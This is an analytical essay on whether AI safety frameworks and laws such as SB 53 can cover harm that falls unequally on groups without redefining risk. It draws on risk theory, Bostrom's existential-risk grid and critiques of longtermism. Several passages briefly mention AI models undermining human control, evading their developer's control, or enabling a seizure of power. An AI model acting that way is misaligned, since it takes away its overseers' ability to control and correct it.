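# Universal risk and unequal harm: whether AI safety frameworks can cover both without redefining risk

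## The question, and what a definition of risk contains

AI safety frameworks are the company documents and laws that set out which dangers from artificial intelligence call for action. In many of them, a danger qualifies if its total harm is large enough, as with mass death, very large economic loss or human extinction. Critics object that this test misses harm that falls mainly on particular groups, and they conclude that the definition of risk has to change. Whether that follows depends on what a definition of risk contains, which engineers, regulators and philosophers were debating long before anyone applied the question to AI.

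*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 and no harm to anyone else. One policy harms 1,000 people chosen at random, while the other harms 1,000 people who all belong to a single identifiable group (the paper's example is poor African Americans). Do the two policies carry the same risk?

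The original case leaves the size of the minority open. If it has 10,000 members, the figures come out like this:

| | Victims drawn at random from everyone | Victims drawn only from the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm | 1,000 units | 1,000 units |
| Chance of harm, averaged over the population | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of harm for a member of the minority | 1% | 10% |
| Chance of harm for anyone else | 1% | 0% |
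| Expected victims inside and outside the minority | 100 and 900 | 1,000 and 0 |

An official who looks only at the total has no reason to prefer either policy. The total is an aggregate measure, which combines everyone's harm into one number without showing who suffers it. Individual risk is a given person's probability of suffering harm, and for a member of the minority it differs tenfold between the two policies.

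If person *i* has probability *p*ᵢ of suffering one unit of harm, the expected total harm is *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ, and very different lists of probabilities can have the same sum. In an extreme pair of cases that Beckers and colleagues take from earlier work, one policy is certain to harm a particular person, and the other gives each of *n* people a 1/*n* chance of the same harm. The expected total is 1 under both policies. Adding harm across people also assumes that one person's unit of harm is interchangeable with another's.

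### What the general definitions leave open

In everyday English, a risk is a situation in which something bad may or may not happen. Technical uses of the word are narrower, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common ones: an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, its expected value, and the situation of someone who decides with known probabilities. Expected value has become the standard technical sense in many disciplines. The analyst multiplies the probability of an event by a measure of its severity, very often the number of deaths, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,000 deaths counts the same as one certain death. This usage came into risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American study of nuclear accidents. By this measure, each of the two policies has an expected harm of 1,000 units.

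Six years later, the engineers Kaplan and Garrick (1981) objected to the multiplication in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They start from three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet (*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ), where *s*ᵢ is a scenario, *p*ᵢ its probability and *x*ᵢ the damage it would do. The risk is the whole set of triplets. To draw it as a curve, the analyst orders the scenarios by damage and plots the probability of reaching each level of damage or worse. Kaplan and Garrick prefer "probability and consequence" to "probability times consequence", because the product makes a rare disaster equal to a frequent nuisance. They accept that an analyst can reduce the curve to one number, but only with "a great loss of information".

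The triplet can represent the difference between the two policies. Kaplan and Garrick let the damage *x* have several dimensions, such as loss of life and loss of property. An analyst could likewise separate harm to the minority from harm to everyone else, giving (1,000, 0) for one policy and, on average, (100, 900) for the other. But the definition doesn't require this. Kaplan and Garrick's table of the danger from a trainload of spent nuclear fuel has rows for numbers of people and columns for radiation doses, but doesn't record which people live beside the track. At the middle of the seven doses, it gives a chance of about five in a million that 100 or more people receive that dose.

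They also hold that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same risk. That can be true only if the two have already agreed on what counts as damage, which evidence about the world does not settle.

The definition is still in use. Paté-Cornell (2025) cites it for computing both the probabilities and the consequences of failure scenarios, and TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter for engineers, points out that it permits many different measures of risk. This flexibility is deliberate, and it allows reactor designers and insurers to use the same definition.

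The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) offers a third general definition. Its *Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives can be of any kind and at any level. The guidelines are about risk faced by organizations. They treat outsiders harmed by an organization's decisions as stakeholders, and they define a consequence as an outcome that affects objectives. The answer to the two-policy case therefore depends on the agency's objectives. An agency that aims only to keep total casualties under a ceiling will find no difference between the policies, but one that also aims to protect all residents equally will find a large difference.

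None of the three specifies whose harm counts or how to add one person's harm to another's. Expected value comes closest because people usually apply it to a total, but someone still has to choose what to add up and which people to include.

### Three layers

The phrase "definition of risk" runs together three things that are worth keeping apart.

The general definition of risk is the possibility of harm, usually described by how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. A risk specification is the set of choices that turns this definition into a usable test: whose harm counts, which harms count, how to add them up, and what threshold triggers action. The procedure is how people arrive at a specification and apply it, that is, who does the assessing and on what evidence.

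Shrader-Frechette (1998) drew a similar division in *Risk*, a philosophical encyclopedia entry that separates three questions: who should define risk and how, who should evaluate it and by which rules, and under what conditions it is ethical to impose a risk on society. Regulators also have to specify risk in practice. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, draws on the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin to list five tasks that any risk-based regulator has to carry out. These include deciding who or what is at risk and what level of risk is tolerable, which regulators do whether or not they acknowledge it. In European meat inspection, for instance, the risk is to public health, and inspectors measure it by the presence of bacteria such as *Salmonella*.

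Even counting deaths requires choosing a measure. The National Academies' *Judgment in the Risk Decision Process*, a chapter from a 1996 American report on how public bodies describe risks, lists nine, including deaths per million people, per facility, per ton of chemical produced and per million dollars of product. The choice can reverse the conclusion. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mining became much safer in accidental deaths per ton of coal but slightly more dangerous in deaths per employee. A government that needs a fixed amount of coal will look at the first figure and a miners' union at the second, and neither is mistaken. Treating all deaths as equal is also a value judgment. In the chapter's example, a plain count gives the same weight to a motorcyclist and the pedestrian he hits, although only the motorcyclist chose the danger.

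All three layers appear in another case from the National Academies. Chester, Pennsylvania, was then a city of about 40,000 people, largely low-income African Americans. It already had two oil refineries, a trash incinerator, several badly contaminated waste sites and a plant for treating infectious materials. When a company proposed to add a soil decontamination plant, the state environmental agency planned the usual assessment, which would estimate the new plant's emissions and the extra health risk to residents. Community representatives replied that the city was already carrying more than its share. The regional office of the federal Environmental Protection Agency then agreed to a different study that would cover the combined pollution from all sources, examine how the hazards interacted in people whose health might already be poor, and compare Chester with richer towns nearby.

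Both studies use the same general definition of risk, the probability and severity of harm to health. The specification changed to include a new baseline and a comparison between groups because people outside the agency had taken part in the procedure. This case shows that a complaint about unequal harm can change an official risk assessment without changing the general definition, though one case cannot show that the definition never needs changing.

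A demand to "change the definition of risk" can therefore target any of the three layers, and each layer can change without the others. An assessment panel with members from the minority might still use only a total, and a ministry might replace the total with a group-by-group measure without consulting anyone in those groups. So the critics could be right about one layer and wrong about another. The two-policy case is a strong objection to using an aggregate measure alone, but a much weaker one to Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, which allow analysts to record who suffers. A critic can fairly reply that allowing this helps little if analysts hardly ever do it.

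### Distributional harm

The second policy concerns distributional harm, which is harm considered by how it is spread among people, especially when one group bears far more than its share. This definition needs a benchmark for "share". The obvious one is share of the population, by which a minority that makes up a tenth of the population but all of the victims bears ten times its share. Another benchmark could also consider who benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the distribution of a risk and of its benefits among the morally relevant features of imposing a risk that probability and severity leave out. By that standard, a group that bears most of the risk and gets most of the benefit is in a different position from a group that bears the risk without the benefit.

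Three neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with it.

Bias in a model's outputs, such as a higher error rate for some faces than for others, is a property of the system. It may harm nobody if the system is never used outside the laboratory. And a system with the same error rate for everyone will still harm people unequally if the authorities use it in only one neighbourhood.

An unfair procedure is a fault in how people reach a decision, which is separate from how evenly the harm falls. For example, a government can spread harm evenly without consulting anyone, and a fair lottery can by chance pick most of its losers from one village.

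Ordinary inequality covers differences in income, health or power that existed before the event. These differences can turn equal exposure into unequal harm, as the residents of Chester argued about the proposed plant, but they are not themselves harm from the event. The boundary is hardest to draw here because the worse off a group already is, the smaller the share of its suffering that any single new hazard accounts for.

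"Harm" in this term covers expected harm as well as harm that has already happened. Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, reserve "harm" for damage that has occurred and "risk" for negative impacts still to come. They complain that academics and companies confuse the two; a Microsoft taxonomy, for example, classes "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm. The distinction is useful, but the distribution of harm can be either forecast or taken from records, and the question of who bears the harm is the same in both cases.

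### Two research communities

Much of the argument about unequal harm is between researchers in AI ethics and researchers in AI safety. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, with Serena Oduro, 2026) gives working definitions of both fields. AI ethics is research on the harms AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, unaccountable decisions and unjustly distributed burdens. It grew out of studies of systems already in use, in areas such as health care and internet search. AI safety is research on understanding highly capable systems, securing them and making them behave as intended, to prevent misuse, loss of human control, help with weapons of mass destruction and other catastrophes. It developed mainly outside universities, around a shared concern with long-term and catastrophic risk.

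These definitions are also choices. Silva deliberately adopts the narrow sense of "safety" because it determines when companies must act, and notes that the *International AI Safety Report*, a broad scientific assessment, also includes malfunctions and systemic risks. Pownall and Kanayama observe that many people use the two names interchangeably. A claim that "AI safety ignores discrimination" may be true in the narrow sense and false in the broad one.

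### Four possible answers

Suppose the critics are right that current practice overlooks some distributional harm. At least four responses are open.

The lightest change is to report harm by group. The definition, the rule of addition and the threshold all stay, and assessors publish a breakdown beside the total. The two policies would both still score 1,000, but anyone reading the assessment could see how the harm was divided among groups. In February 1994, a US executive order directed federal agencies to do something similar by making equity a routine part of their risk analyses. Whether a breakdown changes any decision depends on who reads it and what power they have.

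A regulator could also change the specification so that distribution affects the result and not only the report. For example, it could give extra weight to disproportionate harm or set a separate limit for the worst-affected group. The second policy would then score worse than the first or fail the test. Someone would have to choose the groups, weights and limits.

Some critics want to change the concept of risk itself. Fry argues that it is inherently normative, reproduces dominant ideas about whose interests matter most, and excludes marginalised groups. On this view, a better weighting would not remove the source of the problem. Silva takes a related position, drawing on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as representing all of humanity. Silva concludes that the scope of AI safety determines "whose harm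 counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias". Taken alone, that statement describes a specification, and a reader could accept it without accepting Wynter's account of where the specification came from. The larger claim, that the concept itself is at fault, needs a separate argument.

The remaining response is to keep safety narrow and deal with unequal harm through discrimination law, health regulators, labour inspectors and the courts. Divided responsibilities are common in government; the National Academies mention agencies that consider few outcomes because the law gives them few duties. A safety office could then score the two policies equally and leave another body to stop the second. This works only if the other body exists, has jurisdiction over AI systems and can act in time.

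Some of these responses combine easily. A government could require reporting by group and still leave the remedy to discrimination law. But redefining risk fits badly with a narrow safety field, because the people who want the new definition object to that division of labour.

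## What it means to call a risk universal

A narrow AI safety field is easiest to defend if the dangers it studies threaten everyone while discrimination harms only some people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) relies on a similar contrast to argue that the benefits of AI do not justify a serious chance of extinction. It rejects the comparison to weighing a new drug's benefits against its side effects because the risks from AI are "not localized but global". People could not opt out of extinction the way a patient can refuse a drug.

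Some critics distrust appeals to humanity as a whole. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, observes that researchers on existential risk answer the question "safety for whom?" with all of humanity, which specifies nobody in particular. Wang cites the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who suggests that writing about AI has long assumed a universal subject. For example, a feminist critic will ask who S is when a logician writes that subject S knows some proposition. Wang also recalls what Kamala Harris, then US vice president, asked at the time of Britain's 2023 AI safety summit: if an abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfake photographs, "is that not existential for her?"

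### Four claims

Calling a risk universal can amount to any of four claims.

- Shared exposure: everyone faces some chance of the harm.
- Equal severity: the harm is as bad for one person it reaches as for any other.
- Typical person: an analyst can study one average person and apply the answer to everybody.
- Common standard: everyone would judge the outcome by the same idea of what is bad.

Any one of these four claims can be true while the other three are false. If all technological progress stopped for good, everyone would be exposed to the halt. But a patient waiting for a cure would lose far more than a healthy farmer, the average of their losses would describe neither, and people would disagree about whether the halt was a disaster.

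A harm can be equally severe for everyone it affects without being universal in other senses. When a government floods a valley for a reservoir, for example, every household there loses the same kind of home and its family graves. People elsewhere lose nothing, so the national average describes neither group. The villagers may also believe that nothing can repair their loss, even if officials think compensation does.

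Whether a typical person can stand for everyone depends on the decision being made. A company that insures luggage can use its average claim to check that premiums will cover payouts, even though some customers travel without luggage, others lose anything from a toothbrush to a wedding dress, and they would never agree on which loss is worst. The same average would not help a customer decide whether to buy the policy.

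An inherited disease can be a universal risk in the sense that practically everyone thinks it is bad, but in no other sense. Only carriers of the gene can develop it, some become much sicker than others, and the average risk is too low for carriers and too high for non-carriers.

Suchman's question about S concerns the typical person, as does Silva's complaint that the scope of AI safety lets some people's well-being stand for all of humanity's. Harris instead asks how large a group a harm must reach before it counts as existential.

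### Scope and intensity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), describes the magnitude of a risk along three dimensions. Scope is the size of the group at risk, intensity is how badly the outcome would affect each individual in the group, and probability is the best current estimate of its chance of happening. Scope and intensity together produce six boxes, which Bostrom fills with these examples:

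| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of your car | Death |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

An existential risk is both global and terminal. A terminal harm destroys its targets or does them such lasting damage that they lose most of their chance of the life they want, whereas people can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it.

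Genocide therefore does not count as an existential risk, even if it kills every member of a people. Bostrom's examples of local terminal harm include the annihilation of several American Indian nations and permanent enslavement. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would count as globally endurable because humanity could eventually recover, though Bostrom adds that it could be terminal for persecuted ethnic groups. He likewise treats a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as possibly terminal for the cities most likely to be hit, but not for humanity. These harms are excluded because of their limited scope, so making them worse for their victims would not make them existential.

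A reader could accept this classification without concluding that genocide matters less. Bostrom says that an endurable risk may still be unacceptable and very serious. The ranking comes from a further step, where he takes the standpoint of humankind as a whole and calls even the world wars and the Black Death "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

The grid also helps with Harris's question. The threatened woman faces a personal risk, which is terminal if it wrecks her chances of the life she wants. Harris was using "existential" for roughly what Bostrom calls terminal. People who describe colonialism as an apocalypse are, in effect, doing the same. A speaker on a University of Oxford (2026) podcast reported the view that for many Indigenous and colonised peoples "the ending has already happened". Such an ending fits in the local row of Bostrom's grid. The disagreement is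 over whether to use the same word for the end of one people's world and the end of everyone's.

Under Bostrom's definitions, an existential risk need not be equally severe for everyone. Intensity is about how badly each individual fares, but the formal definition of existential risk is about the annihilation of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or a permanent, drastic loss of its potential. Extinction is terminal in both senses, since it kills every individual. A permanent tyranny, however, might ruin humanity's potential while the tyrant lives very well, which would make the outcome terminal for humanity but not for every human being.

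### Whose idea of humanity's potential

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) criticizes the common standard. It argues that the study of existential risk grew out of a "Techno-Utopian Approach", which combines transhumanism, the view that exploring posthuman forms of life is valuable; total utilitarianism, the view that we should seek the largest possible sum of well-being; and strong longtermism, the view that concern for the far future should sometimes determine what people do now.

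These values enter through the definition. In 2013 Bostrom revised it to cover the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for "desirable future development", and listed failure to reach technological maturity among the ways this could happen. Cremer and Kemp point out that existential catastrophes then include both a future in which nuclear war soon kills everyone and one in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. This classification treats the second future as a catastrophe, which many people would not, although it does not strictly imply that the two are equally bad.

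Cremer and Kemp's evidence that the underlying values are unusual is suggestive at best. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Neither figure measures what most people want from the distant future, and Cremer and Kemp accept that nobody knows how many would agree with transhumanist premises.

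They also ask who is threatened. Because Bostrom's definition protects Earth-originating intelligent life, *Homo sapiens* could give way to posthuman successors without any existential catastrophe, while permanently ruling out such a change might itself be one. The humanity at risk is therefore not quite the same as the people alive today. Toby Ord, another philosopher in the field, defines the danger in more neutral terms as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He would leave deciding what that potential is to a "Long Reflection" after the worst dangers have passed. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to a potential before deciding what it consists of.

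Their remedy is to separate the subjects. Scientists would study what could cause global catastrophe or human extinction and how likely it is. Whether extinction would be bad and which kinds of society are worth wanting would be ethical questions. They expect much more agreement about extinction than about potential, and write that "it is easier to identify universal extinction risks than universal existential risks".

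The first version of their paper drew objections in 2021, when Cremer announced it in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and funds much of this research.) One commenter thought the paper took on too much, asserted parts of its case without arguing for them, and ignored answers its opponents had already given. Commenters also disputed a sentence, kept in the 2024 version, which says that people who value virtue, freedom or equality might see nothing abhorrent in a long future without industry. A commenter answered that 48.6% of infants and children would die in such a future. Someone else replied that such a future was tolerable under some moral codes and not under others, which was the paper's point.

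The objection about child deaths has merit, because people don't have to be transhumanists to think these deaths are bad. This suggests that people with different values can agree on particular evils, though that is much less than agreeing on humanity's potential.

Greaves (2023) raises a harder problem for the proposed separation in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. A definition limited to premature extinction contains no value terms, but it leaves out other outcomes that worry the same researchers, such as a permanent world dictatorship. Philosophers also disagree about whether extinction would be enormously bad. It is unclear what "person-affecting" views, which judge outcomes by what they do to particular people, imply about future people who would never exist. Other views give relieving suffering much more weight than adding happiness, and some writers think the harm humans do to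 animals outweighs the good of human survival. A descriptive definition lets people agree on which events count and still disagree about how bad they are.

Cremer and Kemp could accept most of this, since they want to argue about badness separately. But it means that choosing extinction as the subject is already a judgement about what matters.

People can also condemn extinction for different reasons. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen describes some who care about the many flourishing lives that would never begin, and others who think humanity itself is worth conserving. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, says that writers on extinction do not clearly agree on what "humanity" means. These differences matter little when trying to deflect an asteroid, but they matter a great deal when deciding whether the replacement of humans by digital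 minds would count as extinction.

### Beck and the distribution of hazards

Sociologists had an earlier version of this dispute, about pollution and nuclear accidents. In *Risk Society*, Ulrich Beck (1986) argued that as modernization continues, conflicts over the distribution of risk join those over the distribution of wealth. In *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?*, Mythen (2005) summarizes Beck's contrast between social goods, such as healthcare, jobs and income, and social bads, such as environmental damage, terrorism and nuclear accidents. Goods are "sectoral" because some people win and others lose, while bads are supposed to reach everyone.

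Beck called one of the mechanisms the boomerang effect. Scambler (2018), in *Sociological Theorists*, describes it as the way a catastrophe in one part of the world affects all the others, with examples ranging from pesticides in food production to rising sea levels. On this view, rich countries cannot confine the damage to poor ones.

In *Risk society and the distribution of bads*, Curran (2013) takes Beck to mean that an egalitarian distribution of risk will replace the hierarchy of class, and disputes this. Beck's remark that the new conflicts *join* the old ones is milder than that. But according to a 2017 LSE review of Curran's later book, Curran also objects that Beck neglects gradations of risk. This objection matters most here, and it applies even on the milder reading. For example, a whole city may breathe polluted air, but people with money can live upwind of the factory.

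Environmental justice researchers, who study where pollution goes and who lives there, make the same point about race. The largely African American city of Chester fits their argument. Its air may also drift over richer towns, but the refineries and waste plants were in the city itself.

In *Beck's creative challenge to class analysis* (2018), Curran credits Beck with an immense influence on the study of class, though mostly not because other scholars accepted his original claims. Beck's own position also became harder to caricature. His later working paper, *Risk, class, crisis, hazards and cosmopolitan solidarity/risk community*, calls class "too soft a category" for the explosive inequality of a world of global risks. This complaint that talk of class understates inequality is hard to reconcile with the idea that global hazards make people equal.

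Distinguishing exposure from vulnerability resolves much of the disagreement. Vulnerability is a feature of a person or group that makes the same event more likely to harm them, or to harm them more. Cremer and Kemp note that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change treats vulnerability and exposure as separate components of risk, alongside the hazard itself and people's responses to it. The boomerang effect is an argument that exposure is shared. Beck's critics reply that exposure comes in degrees, and that two people with the same exposure can differ in vulnerability. These claims can both be true of the same polluted river. It would be a mistake to infer from "nobody escapes" that everybody is in the same position, and writers who call AI risks global can also make this mistake.

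### Extinction, a pandemic and a seizure of power

The four claims come out differently for three dangers that AI safety researchers discuss.

| | Extinction | Engineered pandemic | Seizure of power with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared exposure | Yes, and equal | Usually | Nearly, apart from the new rulers |
| Equal severity | Roughly | No | No, some people gain |
| Typical person | Only for the probability | Only for prevention | No |
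| Common standard | Widely, with exceptions | Almost entirely | Widely, outside the ruling group |

If an event kills everyone, each person's chance of dying in it is the chance that it happens. With a 1% chance of extinction, rich and poor people each face a 1% risk. Dividing the expected number of deaths by the population also gives 1%, so the total is enough to work out each person's risk. In the two-policy case, by contrast, the same total was compatible with a tenfold risk for the minority. Equal risk under extinction follows from the definition of extinction and requires no measurement. Severity is nearly equal as well, although a child loses more years than a ninety-year-old.

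Even when a risk is universal, the benefits and the responsibility are unequal. The owners of an AI company stand to gain much more from a dangerous project than a subsistence farmer does, and they have far more say in whether it goes ahead. People also differ in the risks they would take. Someone with a fatal illness might accept a larger gamble on a cure than a healthy teenager would. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests keeping existential risk below a negligible level, such as 0.001% per century. One number can describe everyone's danger of extinction, but whoever sets the limit also decides whose willingness to gamble prevails.

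Suppose an engineered virus infects all of a country's 1,000,000 people and kills 1% of the 800,000 who can reach a good hospital and 4% of the 200,000 who cannot. In this hypothetical example, each group loses 8,000 people, and the average death rate is 1.6%, which matches neither group's risk. A developer deciding whether an AI model should help design such a virus can ignore the difference in death rates, because stopping the virus protects both groups. A health ministry with too little vaccine has to consider it, because if a dose gives full protection, it prevents four times as many deaths per person among those who cannot reach a good hospital.

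A biological weapon might also harm only some people. Swali (2023), in *Gender is the missing frontier at the UK's AI Safety Summit*, warns that such weapons can damage fertility and reproductive health in ways that differ by gender, and that AI could be used to model pathogens for attacks on a particular gender. Swali does not estimate how likely this is. A pathogen that spared half the population would fail even the test of shared exposure, yet it could still kill enormous numbers of people.

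The seizure of power departs furthest from equal harm. Greaves counts a regime as an existential catastrophe if it uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and leaves *most* future people in very bad conditions. Some people benefit, so the effects differ in direction as well as in size, and averaging rulers with subjects would make the outcome look milder than it is for nearly everyone. In one of Greaves's examples, the dictatorship qualifies even though it has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. If it fell after ten years, Bostrom would class it with the short-lived Reich, as an endurable harm to humanity and possibly a terminal one for the people it persecuted.

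Greaves adds that people who doubt that extinction would be very bad are still likely to count a totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe. So there may be wider agreement about takeover, whose harms are the most unequal of the three risks, than about extinction, which affects everyone equally.

### What a framework needs

A safety framework needs only a modest common standard. The people who write it and the people it is meant to protect have to agree that certain outcomes, such as mass death or permanent tyranny, are bad enough to prevent. They can disagree about why, and about what humanity should become. Cremer and Kemp propose something similar, which is to start with dystopias that most theories of value would reject. Even if the list is short, people can still disagree about who should write it.

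Only some of the arguments that framework authors might use require everyone to be at risk. Bostrom describes existential risk as "a menace for everybody". From this he infers that reducing it is a global public good, which markets may undersupply, and that national sovereignty is no excuse for inaction. Those arguments depend on everyone being in danger, but a rule against helping to kill thousands of people applies equally well to an attack on one city.

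The definition of a universal risk can drop the requirement that the harm be equally severe for everyone. A framework with that requirement would have to exclude the seizure of power, and probably pandemics. Considering the harm to a typical person still helps in deciding whether to prevent an event that would harm people on a huge scale, but it is a poor way to identify who needs protection if prevention fails. If evidence shows that a pandemic would kill more poor people than rich people, an AI developer still has no reason to take pandemics off its list of risks, but the people planning the response have good reason to stop planning for an average patient.

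## How current frameworks and laws define the risks they act on

In frontier safety frameworks, AI developers state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Both these frameworks and the newest laws on advanced AI define the risks they act on by a short list of dangers and a minimum level of harm. Neither requires action on a harm that is missing from the list or falls below that level, although other policies and laws may still apply to it.

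A hypothetical case shows what each definition covers. A public agency screens applications for income support with a system built on a widely used AI model. Over a year, the system wrongly turns down 40,000 of the million people who qualify. One minority accounts for 100,000 of the people who qualify and 30,000 of those wrongly turned down. Its members therefore have a 30% chance of losing the money, compared with about 1.1% for everyone else. The people turned down lose an average of $10,000 each before the agency notices, or $400 million in total.

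### Thresholds with and without numbers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI set the bar high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. The benefits case falls far short of it, since 40,000 people would each have to lose $5 million for their losses to total $200 billion.

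Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no such figure and deliberately adopts no statutory definition of "catastrophic risk". It uses the term in its ordinary sense, for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It does give a benchmark for novel chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic is concerned with events at least as bad as COVID-19. This version took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in early December.

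Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses "severe" harm, a term its glossary does not define. The April 2026 version added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. This tier covers weapons and the danger of a model undermining human control, both of which the framework already addressed, so it adds no new kinds of harm.

None of the three definitions refers to how harm is spread among people. Anthropic comes closest when it says that, from the perspective of the world at large, it wants the benefits of its models to exceed their costs. But this compares total benefits with total costs, so a model could pass even if one group received the benefits and another suffered the harm. Anthropic also mentions disruptions to the global balance of power, which concerns how power is distributed between states.

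Vague thresholds are common in the industry. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Anthropic and Google have since revised their frameworks but still use such words. Without a number, Google is formally free to decide whether the loss of 40,000 people's income counts as severe.

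### Conditions other than size

A lower threshold might not bring the benefits case in. For example, under its framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria, and severity is one of them.

The benefits case easily meets two of the other criteria. The risk is plausible because a biased recommendation could lead in a few steps to unpaid rent. It is also measurable because a tester could submit pairs of applications that differ only in signs of the applicant's background.

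The 40,000 refusals probably fail OpenAI's requirement that the outcome be "net new", meaning that no one could have brought it about at the same scale and cost with the tools available around 2021. Governments have wrongly withheld benefits with much simpler software. In the 2010s, for example, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. If an AI system made such errors far cheaper or more widespread, the outcome might count as new, but the 40,000 refusals do not clearly meet that standard.

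The last criterion is that the harm is felt immediately or has no feasible remedy. A family that cannot pay its rent feels the harm immediately, even if the agency later repays the money. So the case meets three of the five criteria. Even if OpenAI lowered its severity threshold to 10,000 people losing their income, the case would probably still fail on novelty.

The novelty test exists because a developer deciding whether to release a model has to know what the model would add to existing dangers. But discrimination is an old harm, so a test for new outcomes will often leave it out even when a new technology perpetuates it.

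OpenAI used the same criteria in 2025 to remove persuasion from the framework. It decided that risks such as political manipulation did not qualify and that many of them needed solutions from society as a whole. It still prohibits using its products to manipulate political views and studies bias in those products separately.

The other two companies also address such harms outside their frontier frameworks. Anthropic refers readers to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts, and Google refers them to its wider responsibility practices. When a frontier framework omits discrimination, a model that discriminates does not trigger the framework's consequences, but the omission does not prove that the company ignores discrimination.

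### What crossing a threshold sets off

Companies use the severity threshold mainly to decide which capabilities to watch. After that, they act on the results of capability tests. For biological weapons, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level when it gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat. OpenAI must then put safeguards in place before it deploys the model. At the "Critical" level, which includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

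Similarly, when a model reaches a critical level, Google writes a safety case, an argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A governance body must agree before an external release.

Anthropic has loosened the link between test results and its decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It now publishes risk reports that explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

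These procedures suit a model that is dangerous because it can do something well. In the benefits case, the model does an ordinary job badly, and the amount of harm depends on the agency's rules, its staff and how quickly people can appeal. A broader definition of harm would therefore need different tests, some of which could happen only after release.

Comparisons with other companies' models would also need care if the frameworks covered discrimination. When Google judges whether its safeguards are adequate, it considers what other public models can do and how well their developers have protected them, because a release adds little danger if other models already pose the same danger. OpenAI allows itself a limited adjustment for a similar reason. If every model on the market treated a minority equally badly, one more such model would appear to add almost no risk under this method. The residents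 of Chester objected to a similar baseline when the state planned to assess one new plant without counting the pollution they already had.

A harm missing from a company's list of risks is unlikely to be added later. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks and concentrated on categories they had chosen in advance. These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more in practice.

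### From company policy to law

These choices matter more now because, according to GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, as expected in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acted without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person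 did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

The benefits case meets none of the three parts of this definition. Each victim would have to lose more than $25,000 for the total to exceed $1 billion. A year of separate refusals is hard to call a single incident, though a lawyer might argue that one faulty software update caused them all. The model has not helped with a weapon, committed a listed crime or escaped anyone's control.

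Suppose that 60 of the people refused support die because they cannot afford insulin. The deaths exceed the limit of 50, but the law does not treat the danger as catastrophic because the model's conduct is not on the list. This would be true even if California lowered the limit to one death.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company complies with SB 53 and European rules, uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or loss from a single incident. OpenAI (2026) says that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. That document's threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or a financial loss more than a hundred times that in the newer framework. In both documents, OpenAI assesses risk by how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, so it could satisfy a new law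 with a new specification and keep the same concept of risk.

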